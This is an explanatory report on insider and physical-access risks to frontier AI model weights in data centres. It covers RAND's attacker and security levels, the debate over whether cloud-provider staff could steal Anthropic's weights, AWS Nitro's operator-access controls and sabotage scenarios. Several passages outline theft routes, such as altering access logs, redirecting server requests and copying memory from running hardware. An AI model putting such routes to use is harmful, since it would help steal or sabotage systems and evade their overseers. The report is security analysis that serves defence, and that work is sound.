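# Insider and physical-access risk at data centres that train and host frontier AI models

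## The buildings, the machines and the people who can reach them

Frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, are trained and run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings that supply thousands of computers with power, cooling and network connections. The company that trains a model (its developer) often owns neither the building nor the computers. Another company, the provider, may own both, employ the technicians who repair the computers, and hire other firms for guards, electricians and cleaners. Many people who don't work for the developer can therefore get physical access to the computers that hold its model.

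Security specialists disagree about how much that matters. Some think a model is no more secure than the building it runs in. Others think that cloud providers already isolate their customers well, and that current controls are adequate because physical attacks are unlikely.

Most of the argument concerns the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would want them. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and know-how, while using a stolen one takes only enough chips to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

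### Where the weights are

A training cluster is a large group of accelerators (chips such as GPUs or TPUs) that work together on one model. The chips sit in servers, the servers in racks, and the racks in rows in a room called a data hall. Very fast links connect the chips. A single Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack can move 130 terabytes a second between its chips, according to VentureBeat.

No single chip can hold a frontier model, so the training software splits it up. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving the state of training runs, describes the usual methods. Some divide each table of numbers across several chips, and others put successive groups of layers on different servers. Developers also often run several copies of the whole model at once, each working through different data. A big cluster can therefore contain many complete copies of the model, each spread across several chips.

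Those pieces of the weights are in the accelerators' own memory, where the chips process them unencrypted. Weights also pass through the servers' ordinary memory on the way to storage, and some systems keep a spare copy there so that a run can restart quickly after a fault.

Checkpoint storage matters to a thief because it collects in one system the weights and training state that the cluster otherwise holds in fragments. Training runs last for weeks or months and hardware fails along the way, so the software regularly saves a copy of both, called a checkpoint. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which studied this process, found that most of a checkpoint's bulk is optimiser state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for every weight, rather than the weights themselves.

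Weights also move between chips, from servers to storage, and from the training site to wherever the model is served to users. Backups create more copies, as do failed drives that leave the building without being properly destroyed. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

Encryption can protect the copies in storage and on the links, but it helps less during computation. elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter, that the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that lets several customers share one server) and the provider's administrative tools can ordinarily read a machine's working memory. RAND notes that a thief can take one badly guarded copy however well the developer guards the rest.

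### How big a model is

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up about 2 terabytes. A portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold that much, and copying it at one gigabyte per second would take a little over half an hour. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take almost two days.

*LayerCheck* (2026), another checkpointing paper, used a single test server with eight accelerators of 40 gigabytes each. The trillion-weight model would fill fifty of these accelerators, and even a newer one, with several times the memory, could not hold all of it. The model would, however, just fit in the server's 2,048 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

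A full training snapshot is larger. *TierCheck* counts 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for the same model. Two of those bytes hold the weight itself, and the other twelve hold a more precise master copy and the optimiser's numbers. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the two terabytes of weights.

RAND treats the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because unauthorised copying of terabytes is easier to notice or block. This is a fair point about copies sent over a network, but it applies less to a drive that someone carries out of the building. In that case, the hard part is getting readable weights onto the drive.

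### Training a model and serving it

Training happens at a few very large sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows them down. Besides weights, these sites hold the checkpoints of unfinished models, the training data and the code, and some of the code contains methods that competitors do not know. Size does not protect these methods, because a valuable technique may be short enough to pass on in conversation, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They add that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

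Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Developers put copies of the weights in many regions, partly to be near their customers and partly because no single site has enough capacity. Much of the public dispute is about these serving sites, and conclusions about them do not automatically apply to training sites. An intruder at a serving site could hope to steal a finished model, while one at a training site might also find the next model or be able to sabotage it.

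Sites that serve models are hard to seal off because users expect to reach the model online at any hour. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that would only run trained models and would be strongly protected against the most capable states. It describes them as unsuitable for general use because of their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

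### Who owns the building

A developer that controls its own site chooses the guards, the technicians and the rules. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. Even there, construction crews and equipment vendors come from outside the company.

Other developers rent from a hyperscale provider, one of the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider owns the machines, runs the site and serves many customers with the same staff and procedures. The developer gets computing power under a contract and normally has no say in who enters the data hall.

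Specialist AI clouds, such as CoreWeave, rent out accelerators and little else. They are younger companies, and many lease their buildings. That can lead to colocation, where several companies rent space for their own servers in a building that another company runs. A developer's model may then be on machines that one firm owns, a second guards and a third repairs. Each arrangement changes who can hire and dismiss the people on site.

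*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that AI data centres have so far mostly been treated as ordinary data centres, with no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for them.

### From the fence to the memory

Practice varies between sites, but the layers of access are much the same everywhere.

The outermost layer is the fence. Guards, delivery drivers and building crews go through it every day. The transformers, generators and cooling equipment often stand between the fence and the data hall, so an electrician or a cooling engineer can switch off many servers without entering the hall.

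The building contains offices, loading bays and storerooms. Cleaners, visitors and maintenance staff can reach these areas, and new servers being delivered and broken drives being removed pass through them.

Fewer people have a badge for the data hall. Technicians go in to repair machines, contractors to lay cables, and guards to patrol. Some sites let cleaners in with an escort. The racks may have locked doors or cages around them. The people who usually work on them are the provider's technicians, who replace failed drives and accelerators, and engineers from the equipment vendor.

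Each server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators remotely restart the machine, view its screen or replace its low-level software, regardless of what the main system is doing. Operations staff connect to it over a separate network, usually from outside the building. A technician at the rack can also connect to it with a cable.

No ordinary job involves physically accessing the data in a server's memory. Administrators with high privileges may be able to read it through software, and someone who has opened the server and has the right equipment may be able to attack the memory directly.

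An administrator in another country can therefore reach the innermost layers without passing through the outer ones, such as the fence. A cleaner may walk between the racks every night and have no password for anything. But RAND considers any service worker with access to a room that contains sensitive equipment a possible way in for an attacker, even if the work has nothing to do with the equipment.

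### Theft, sabotage and altered hardware

Theft means obtaining a usable copy of the weights. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice. Thiergart stresses that the thief can then remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that nobody any longer controls who uses the model or for what.

Sabotage means damage to a training run or to the site. It can be crude, such as cutting the power or cooling, or quiet, such as corrupting the data or weights so that the model turns out worse than it should. A saboteur does not need to take anything out of the building, so the size of the weights does not make sabotage harder. Thiergart thinks this harm will become more important as AI systems take over more of AI research, because even a short delay might then decide which country leads. Slow, hidden damage is hard to detect whether or not that forecast is correct.

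Someone can alter a component at the factory, in transit or during a repair so that it leaks data or fails later, and they may be long gone by then. This delayed effect is one reason RAND does not regard encryption alone as sufficient against an attacker with physical access. The attacker can leave behind a device that captures passwords or keys when a legitimate user next logs in.

RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the report's highest security level, is also meant to keep models intact and available.

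### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nearly everyone in this field uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts. The scale defines five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand an OC3 attacker. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

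| Attacker | Approximate size of the operation | Level | Main physical measures at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
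| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the machines |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters, strict inspection of devices, hardware that blocks most communication |

RAND's security levels first include insiders as a threat at SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that has only reached SL2. Its example is a senior researcher at the developer. Whether a provider's technician also counts is disputed.

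RAND presents the levels as rough guidance, not as a certification standard, and in 2024 it judged SL5 unachievable. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. She described this as her own impression, since the companies do not publish the information, and the estimate is now more than a year old. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the same levels WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for "weight", to distinguish them from a second set of levels for protecting algorithms.

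RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, or routes towards the weights, in nine categories. Unauthorised physical access is one category and has seven vectors. The experts helped to score how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed:

| Physical route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices, such as USB drives | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
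| Access to devices elsewhere, such as at an employee's home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forcing a way in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus the specific defence that the attack route has to overcome. It counted an attack as a success if it made real progress towards obtaining the weights, even if the attacker did not obtain them. The 3 for a crime syndicate or an insider with direct access therefore does not mean a 40 to 60 per cent chance of stealing a frontier model from a well-guarded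 site.

The figure of seven out of 38 also doesn't measure how much of the danger is physical. RAND counts a cleaner who is let into the room under direct physical access, but it puts a bribed employee under human intelligence, where bribery scores 4 for OC3, and a tampered component under supply chain attacks. One technician could come under all three categories. RAND's experts gave their most varied answers on these categories and on wiretaps and similar methods, though they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

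## The case that a model is no more secure than its host

A developer can vet its researchers, encrypt its storage and watch its own network closely, then load the finished model onto somebody else's servers. Some critics of AI companies think this last step limits how much the earlier precautions can protect the model.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a public Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. In it, Anthropic promised to check that certain models were "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers, including corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, because such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take the models' weights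 from its own company's data centres.

Anthropic staff read the policy differently. The part of the argument about the buildings doesn't depend on which reading is right, and it applies to any developer that rents its servers.

### From the list of regions to the weights

When Habryka wrote, Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer it too. He infers that copies of the weights are in a large number of ordinary commercial data centres, without the extra precautions of the high-security clouds that providers run for governments. The weights may be at fewer sites than the list of regions suggests, since a provider can offer a model in one region and forward the requests to another, but a thief needs only one site.

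The provider also controls most of the evidence about what happens at that site. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic could see the camera footage or tamper-proof records of who had physically accessed the machines. Even if Anthropic could see them, the provider decides where the cameras point, keeps the logs and tells the customer which building a server is in, so the customer would have to rely on the provider's records to check whether the provider was honest.

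The next step is to get unsupervised access to a machine. A technician who wanted to steal weights would have to get past badge readers, colleagues and managers. Habryka instead imagines a team acting on the orders of a senior executive, who can tell the managers to ignore what it is doing. The team could, for example, make small changes to the access logs, or redirect the developer's request for a new server to a machine the team has chosen. In the second case, the developer's own software would load the weights onto that machine, so nobody would need to break into a data hall.

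The last step is getting the unencrypted weights out of the running machine. Habryka considers it extremely difficult to stop people with unlimited physical access from copying a machine's memory, and published hardware attacks partly support him. He also points to a paper in which Anthropic described how to keep data secret from the people who operate a machine. He wrote that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and that its framing and timing suggested Anthropic's own providers did not follow all of them. This is weaker evidence, because a company can publish recommendations for the industry when it already has some of them in place.

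If every step holds, the developer's protection against theft is, in Habryka's words, "at most as good as its compute providers' security". This limit depends on the extraction step. If hardware could keep the weights encrypted even from someone who had the server open on a workbench, a thief could take the developer's machines from a careless provider without obtaining the model.

Using more hosts makes things worse on this view, for the reason RAND gave about badly guarded copies. If three providers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be almost 6 per cent. (These figures are only an illustration.)

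A model can be no more secure than its host and still be well protected. Amazon or Google may well guard a building better than a young AI company could, in which case moving the model in-house would make it easier to steal. But a developer that rents loses the ability to improve the building's security itself or to check how good it is.

### Habryka's estimates

In the discussion under his post, Habryka estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that one of Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft, and about 6 per cent that any of the three would, within the next year, consider an attempt worth the risk.

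He called these figures guesses and did not derive them from data on past thefts or knowledge of the companies' plans. The 6 per cent is the chance of a decision to attempt theft, so the chance of a successful theft would be lower. The year he had in mind ends in November 2026.

He wrote that a theft like this would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, a very big deal but not unprecedented. He called the threat not particularly likely but not implausible, and said that Anthropic's choice to host its models this way was not that reckless. His complaint was that the company had promised protection it probably couldn't deliver.

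People who take the argument seriously also expect the risk to grow, because a better model is more worth stealing. Even a constant 6 per cent a year would add up to about 27 per cent over five years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) likewise treats the threat, including from sophisticated insiders, as rising with the models' capability.

In a postscript, Habryka wrote that, as he understood it, Microsoft's data centres were generally known to be substantially less secure than Google's or Amazon's. He thought the new partnership might therefore have put Claude's weights within reach of many attackers without the resources of a state. He offered no evidence for this and wrote that he was "really not confident" of it. The postscript also involves a different attacker from the rest of the post, an outsider who gets past the provider's defences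 without help from anyone senior.

### Why providers might stay too weak

A host can be the weak point even if none of the provider's staff steal anything. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more worried about ordinary business decisions than about theft by staff. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich used interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and concluded that AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states.

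Their explanation is partly economic. A company that suffers a breach bears only part of the damage. The rest falls on national security and on its competitors, so the company has too little reason to prevent breaches. As a hypothetical example, suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else another $4 billion, and a security measure costing $30 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure would save society as a whole an average of $100 million a year, but the developer would not buy it because its own share of the savings would be only $20 million.

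The provider has even less at stake, since the stolen model belongs to someone else. It could lose a customer and some of its reputation, which would matter to a cloud company but would probably be a smaller loss than the developer's. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they found that the security requirements at AI data centres typically come from contracts with customers. If they are right, the provider supplies the level of security that the developer pays for, which is lower than the public would want.

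IAPS also wants urgent work on weaknesses where several vendors and providers share responsibility for the defence. In these cases, each company can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem.

More spending would not fully solve the problem. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich acknowledge that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, but they think, like RAND, that the size of the weights helps the defender.

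They also argue that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is designed than to add afterwards, and that some can only be included at the design stage. The operators' capital spending in the United States rose by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, so the industry is settling the designs of many buildings at once. Weaknesses in those designs could last as long as the buildings do.

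Harris and Harris give examples of what is hard to change. Electronic equipment leaks faint electromagnetic signals, which a spy with the right receiver can use to work out what the equipment is processing. Defences include metal shielding, a minimum distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, controlled zones around the machines, and fibre-optic cables in place of copper. Several of these affect the layout of the building. Chips are also hard to change, because their makers settle the design long before the chips reach a data centre.

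An expert who works with the leading developers said that reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. He thought that reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Edouard Harris told TIME that the result could be dozens of sites that are "essentially stranded assets".

The brothers go further than IAPS and write that security can't be "bolted on later". Their findings don't fully support that. They describe an attack, but a data centre could block its cheapest versions with simple, inexpensive additions, and they recommend developing security devices for existing chips. Locks, staff checks and rules about working in pairs can also be added later. The argument does hold for shielding, room layout and chip design, which matter most against states, but it doesn't justify delaying the other measures.

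### What Gladstone AI saw and heard

In a year-long investigation, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centres. In November 2024 they visited a data centre housing a large cloud provider's AI clusters, together with former special forces and intelligence personnel who assessed its security. They later spoke to people responsible for security at other such sites.

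They found the protection uneven. For example, it was often hard for visitors to photograph the data halls, but something else, which they redacted, would have been easy.

A former special forces operator said that an attacker could destroy a single component of one data centre for less than $20,000. The security lead at the site, which was worth about $2 billion, was asked how long repairs would take after such an attack. He said at least six months and perhaps a year. Replacement parts for data centres can have waiting lists of several years, so a long outage is believable. However, the security lead's published answer covers only the repair time and does not show whether he agreed that the attack would work.

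This evidence about sabotage supports the view that a training run depends on the security of its building, but it does not settle the question of theft.

The brothers made a stronger claim about theft to TIME. Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, while talking to national security officials and data-centre operators, they learned of an attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre in which attackers stole intellectual property. They also heard of an attempted attack on a component at a similar site that, if successful, would have shut down the whole facility for months.

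Outsiders can check very little of this. The brothers withhold the names of most interviewees, of the company and of the site. They randomised the length of the blacked-out passages, so a reader cannot tell how much is missing. The public account of the theft is third-hand and gives no date, method or description of what the thief took. It could have been a burglary, a bribe or a hack over the internet. TIME saw only a redacted version. The brothers said that an unredacted one had circulated in the White House, which did not respond to TIME's questions.

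Some of this secrecy is justified, because instructions for disabling a $2 billion data centre for $20,000 should not be public. But it means readers have to trust the authors, whose business is advising on such threats.

The independent reactions that Perrigo gathered do not settle whether a model is any more secure than its host. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that Chinese attackers outmatch the AI companies' defences, but his example was a criminal gang's hack of Nvidia, not an attack on a data centre. OpenAI rejected a former researcher's account of two holes in its security as apparently outdated. Those holes were in OpenAI's own systems, so they have little to do with its hosts.

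According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's management controller chips, a claim that market data could confirm or refute. They worry that a compromised supplier could give an attacker control of servers in many data centres at once. A host would then be no more secure than the firms that make its parts. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final installation. No commercial data centre does this, including those that developers own, so owning a data centre instead of renting one removes only part of the risk.

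### Who, how and why

The disagreement about hosts comes down to who has access, what they can get with it, and whether anyone would try.

Estimates of how many people have access vary widely. Habryka thought that 2,000 to 3,000 people might count if the test was access to systems that process Claude's weights, whereas he and others had taken the policy to mean 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee disputed the larger figure, but he and Habryka were partly counting different things, because far fewer people have permission to use the weights than can reach a machine that holds them. The group could also include people who work for neither company, since Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that Chinese and American firms sometimes rent space in the same building.

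What someone can obtain through access is a technical question, and the most important of the three for theft. Engineers can test it by trying to extract the weights from a server of the type that runs these models. If they reliably fail, the number of people who can reach the rack matters much less.

Motive is the hardest to judge, and it depends on the attacker. Habryka's executive has excellent access but would risk an enormous business if caught. A foreign intelligence service has a stronger motive and less to lose, but it first has to recruit someone at the site or get its own person hired. Imagining an attacker with the executive's access and the intelligence service's motive can easily exaggerate the risk, although a government that can give the provider orders might have both.

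## The case that existing cloud controls are adequate for now

Defenders of current practice accept that a provider's staff can physically access the machines, but they make two independent arguments that existing controls are adequate for now. The first is that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read what it is processing. The second is that small groups are the most likely to do serious harm with a stolen model, while a large provider has strong reasons not to steal from its own customers.

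### How AWS keeps its own staff out

In a reply to Habryka on the forum, a commenter made the technical argument that competently built cloud infrastructure stops people from bypassing its access controls even when they can enter the data hall. The commenter wrote that Habryka had confused being near a system with having access to it, and used Amazon Web Services (AWS) to stand for any competently run provider.

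AWS launched a server design called the Nitro System in 2017, and all its modern virtual servers run on it. Anthony Liguori, a vice president and senior engineer at AWS, gives the company's own account in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*.

An ordinary hypervisor gives the provider's administrators full access to the system, including customers' data in memory. AWS wrote a smaller hypervisor for Nitro that manages memory and processor time and has no administrator account with that access. According to Liguori, no person and no other AWS system can log in to one of these servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine.

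Staff still maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, none of which can reach customer data. The system checks each sender's identity and permissions and records every command. The servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed, and only an authorised deployment service can install it, so an engineer cannot simply add a program that copies the memory.

Suppose a technician is replacing a failed part in a server that is running a model. The technician can reach the power supply, the drives and the memory boards, but has no account to log in with and no command that would display the weights. If the developer encrypted its storage, a drive taken from that server should be unreadable. The commenter added that tamper-resistant security chips help enforce these restrictions, so the restrictions don't depend on staff following a rule.

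AWS also sells Nitro Enclaves, which protect a customer's data from the customer's own staff and software. An enclave has its own memory and processor cores, and it supports attestation, which lets the customer check what software is running inside before trusting it. In principle, attestation could also help with one of Habryka's scenarios, in which the provider redirects the developer's request to a machine the provider has chosen. A developer that released its decryption key only after a successful check would not load readable weights onto the wrong machine. However, Liguori describes only the processor cores and memory of enclaves and does not mention accelerators, which run most of a frontier model's computation.

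### What NCC Group examined

Customers don't have to rely entirely on AWS's word for this. AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022. The consultancy's Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the job as an architecture review of the Nitro design, focused on specific claims that AWS makes about the security of its administrative commands. Liguori lists seven claims that the review supported:

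| AWS's claim | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| No provider employee can log in to the host server | Reading weights through an administrator's account |
| No administrative command can access customer content on the host | Misusing a maintenance tool |
| No employee can access content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network drives | Copying weights from storage |
| No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network | Intercepting weights on their way to the server |
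| Administrative commands always require authentication and permission | Anonymous or unapproved maintenance |
| The system always logs administrative commands | Maintenance that leaves no trace |
| Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service | Installing a program that copies the memory |

NCC Group wrote that, "as a matter of design", it had found no gaps in the system that would undermine these claims. AWS's announcement of the review, carried in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, quotes a similar conclusion about whether provider employees could get such access.

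This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that any sufficiently senior administrator can look at a customer's model. Most providers offer much less in their marketing than seven specific claims and a named reviewer.

The evidence is narrower than the commenter suggested, though. An architecture review can find a missing check in a system's design, but it can't establish that every server in every building matches that design years later. The review is also more than three years old.

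None of the seven claims mentions accelerators or a person who opens a server and attaches equipment to it. According to several of them, there is "no mechanism" for an employee to do something, which most naturally means that AWS has not built a way to do it. That reading does not cover a person who connects a probe to the memory, because AWS did not build that way in.

The review also covers only one provider, AWS. Claude was also available through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and the commenter assumed that any competent provider would have similar protection. But AWS said in its announcement that removing operator access was unique when it launched Nitro in 2017. Other providers may have caught up since then, but a review of Nitro can't show whether they have.

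Habryka agreed that nobody can just walk up to a server and take the weights. But he thought a "mildly sophisticated" security team with unlimited physical access to a typical rack running Anthropic's models could get the unencrypted weights. Neither he nor the commenter pointed to a test on such a rack, so their exchange doesn't settle whether a team could do this.

### One dishonest employee or a whole company

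The commenter described these systems as designed to resist individual operators. Habryka's attacker is a team backed by a senior executive, which is harder for Nitro to defend against. AWS writes the hypervisor, signs the software and runs the deployment service, so an executive with authority over all three could order a change that no single technician could make.

If the company ordered a theft, engineers would have to write the change, reviewers would have to approve it, and someone would have to keep quiet about the logs. Each additional person makes the plan more likely to leak. Nitro therefore makes theft by the company harder but not impossible, and it does much more to stop a bribed technician.

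A participant in a related discussion thought it was up to critics to show that existing safeguards were insufficient. Critics had shown that the provider's staff were a possible threat, but had not analysed the safeguards against it. The participant thought the risk would fall substantially if a developer put real effort into checking how Amazon guards against its own insiders, and could be confident that Amazon kept doing so. It is fair to ask critics for an analysis of the safeguards, but hard for them to produce one from outside, because the developer and the provider hold most of the relevant information and publish little of it.

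### Which attackers matter

The other defence is based on what a thief would do with the model. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who replied to Habryka, said that at the capability level in question he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists or small groups. He thought a developer could address that concern with security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers. In his view, theft by a cloud company would not add much to the relevant risks, though he accepted that it could once models became more capable.

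Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows where this reasoning comes from. Anthropic put a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described them as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic science training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is a threshold in its policy.

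Someone with a stolen copy of the model could ask it for help with a weapon over weeks or months without Anthropic being able to monitor the requests. According to the experts Anthropic consulted, most of the danger comes from this kind of repeated help with a long process, since single facts are often easy to find elsewhere.

A cloud company that stole Claude for commercial reasons would pose a different risk from a thief who wanted it to make a weapon. Amazon has no evident wish to make one, and it could hire biologists instead of relying on a chatbot. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it left the most capable attackers out of the standard. It expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

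The argument is stronger for weapons than for other harms. A critic of Anthropic's May 2025 policy change had some sympathy for the view that security was not very important for the weapons threshold, but thought it very important for models that can speed up AI research. Rival AI companies and governments are among those with the most to gain from such a model, and they have the chips and engineers to use it. A standard based on small terrorist groups covers these attackers least.

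A stolen model could also add to the risk of weapons misuse even if the company that stole it has no such plans. The company would have to hide its copy, which might be less well guarded than the original. A small group that could never have stolen the model from Anthropic might be able to steal it from that company. This risk is indirect, and nobody in the dispute estimated its size.

### Would a provider rob its customer?

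Karnofsky doubted that the big cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners with an executive's approval. He also doubted that executives would agree to such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak put this more strongly in an exchange with Habryka on Twitter. He wrote that Microsoft would lose far more if it were caught than it could possibly gain, that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that executives would go to prison. He thought the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers was about zero.

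Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights made Microsoft ten percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was under 10 per cent. The expected gain would be 3 per cent of the company's value. At a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the theft would break even if exposure cost the company 30 per cent of its value, and would have an expected loss if exposure cost more.

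Habryka said the bet didn't look good at the time, but he thought it could within months. The calculation also omits much that favours Hodak. Shareholders would collect most of the gain, while the executive who gave the order would risk prison. A stolen model is also hard to use in secret, because engineers have to adapt it and someone has to explain where the improvement came from.

Habryka's best reply was that companies sometimes commit crimes that make little sense to outsiders. He wrote that Volkswagen had much less to gain from its emissions fraud than Microsoft would from a theft like this. The example shows that legal penalties don't always deter large companies, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often they fail.

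These reasons apply to the provider as a business. A technician who is in debt, or who works for a foreign intelligence service, doesn't lose anything when Microsoft's share price falls. The provider has to defend against that person through technical controls and through how it chooses and supervises its staff.

### What Anthropic promised

The argument turned to the wording of the promise that Habryka thought Anthropic was breaking. The promise comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company quotes in its ASL-3 report. It covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with resources comparable to a state's.

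A footnote divides insiders into two kinds. Basic insiders have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, and Anthropic promised robust controls against them. Sophisticated insiders have permanent access to these systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic excluded them from the standard, along with insiders working for a state.

Anthropic added this exclusion in an update on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard. The critic quoted above thought such a late change suggested that the company had not been complying with the earlier wording. Anthropic may instead have been correcting a promise it had found too broad, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

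Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka in a comment under *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

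Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with the support of a senior executive. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record. Clinton's public statement is compatible with this later answer, because a company can apply the same protections at every site without designing them to stop a provider's executives. But someone who read only the public statement might well have taken it as a denial that such a theft was possible.

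Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, audit logs, penetration tests, approval for access to deployed models and protection against insiders. These requirements are extensive and give Clinton's statement some substance.

However, almost everything on the list concerns software and procedures. The physical attacks Anthropic describes are break-ins at offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercion of employees. Its examples of physical security also mainly concern offices. It treats attacks on cloud providers as part of the supply chain and does not describe someone working on a server in a data hall.

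One of Anthropic's newer controls limits how much data can leave over the network from the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, this would slow down a thief who tried to take them that way, but not one who copied them directly from the hardware.

### Two readings of "insider"

Habryka understood an insider to be someone who works for Anthropic, or at most one of its contractors. On his reading, an Amazon employee who steals the weights is an outside attacker, and a corporate espionage team at Amazon is one of the groups the policy names. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was the unusual one. He also reported that the chatbots Claude and Gemini gave the same reading as his, but their answers are weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff meant when they wrote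 the policy.

The policy's text gives him some support. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers and attaches its footnote about insiders to those words. A reader would not normally expect a footnote on internal employees to be about another company's staff.

Karnofsky thought that people with authorised access formed a natural group, whichever company employed them. They are all hard to defend against for much the same reasons, and the company already has an interest in keeping the group small and checking who is in it. He said the definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was closer to his view. A search of RAND's 2024 report for "insider" found that the word almost always referred to employees, though one passage might include others.

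They also disagreed about what counts as access. The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, and Habryka used that test to estimate that 2,000 to 3,000 people have access, rather than 50 to 100. The policy makes no promise about sophisticated insiders, so if the larger figure is right, that exclusion would apply to 20 to 60 times as many people.

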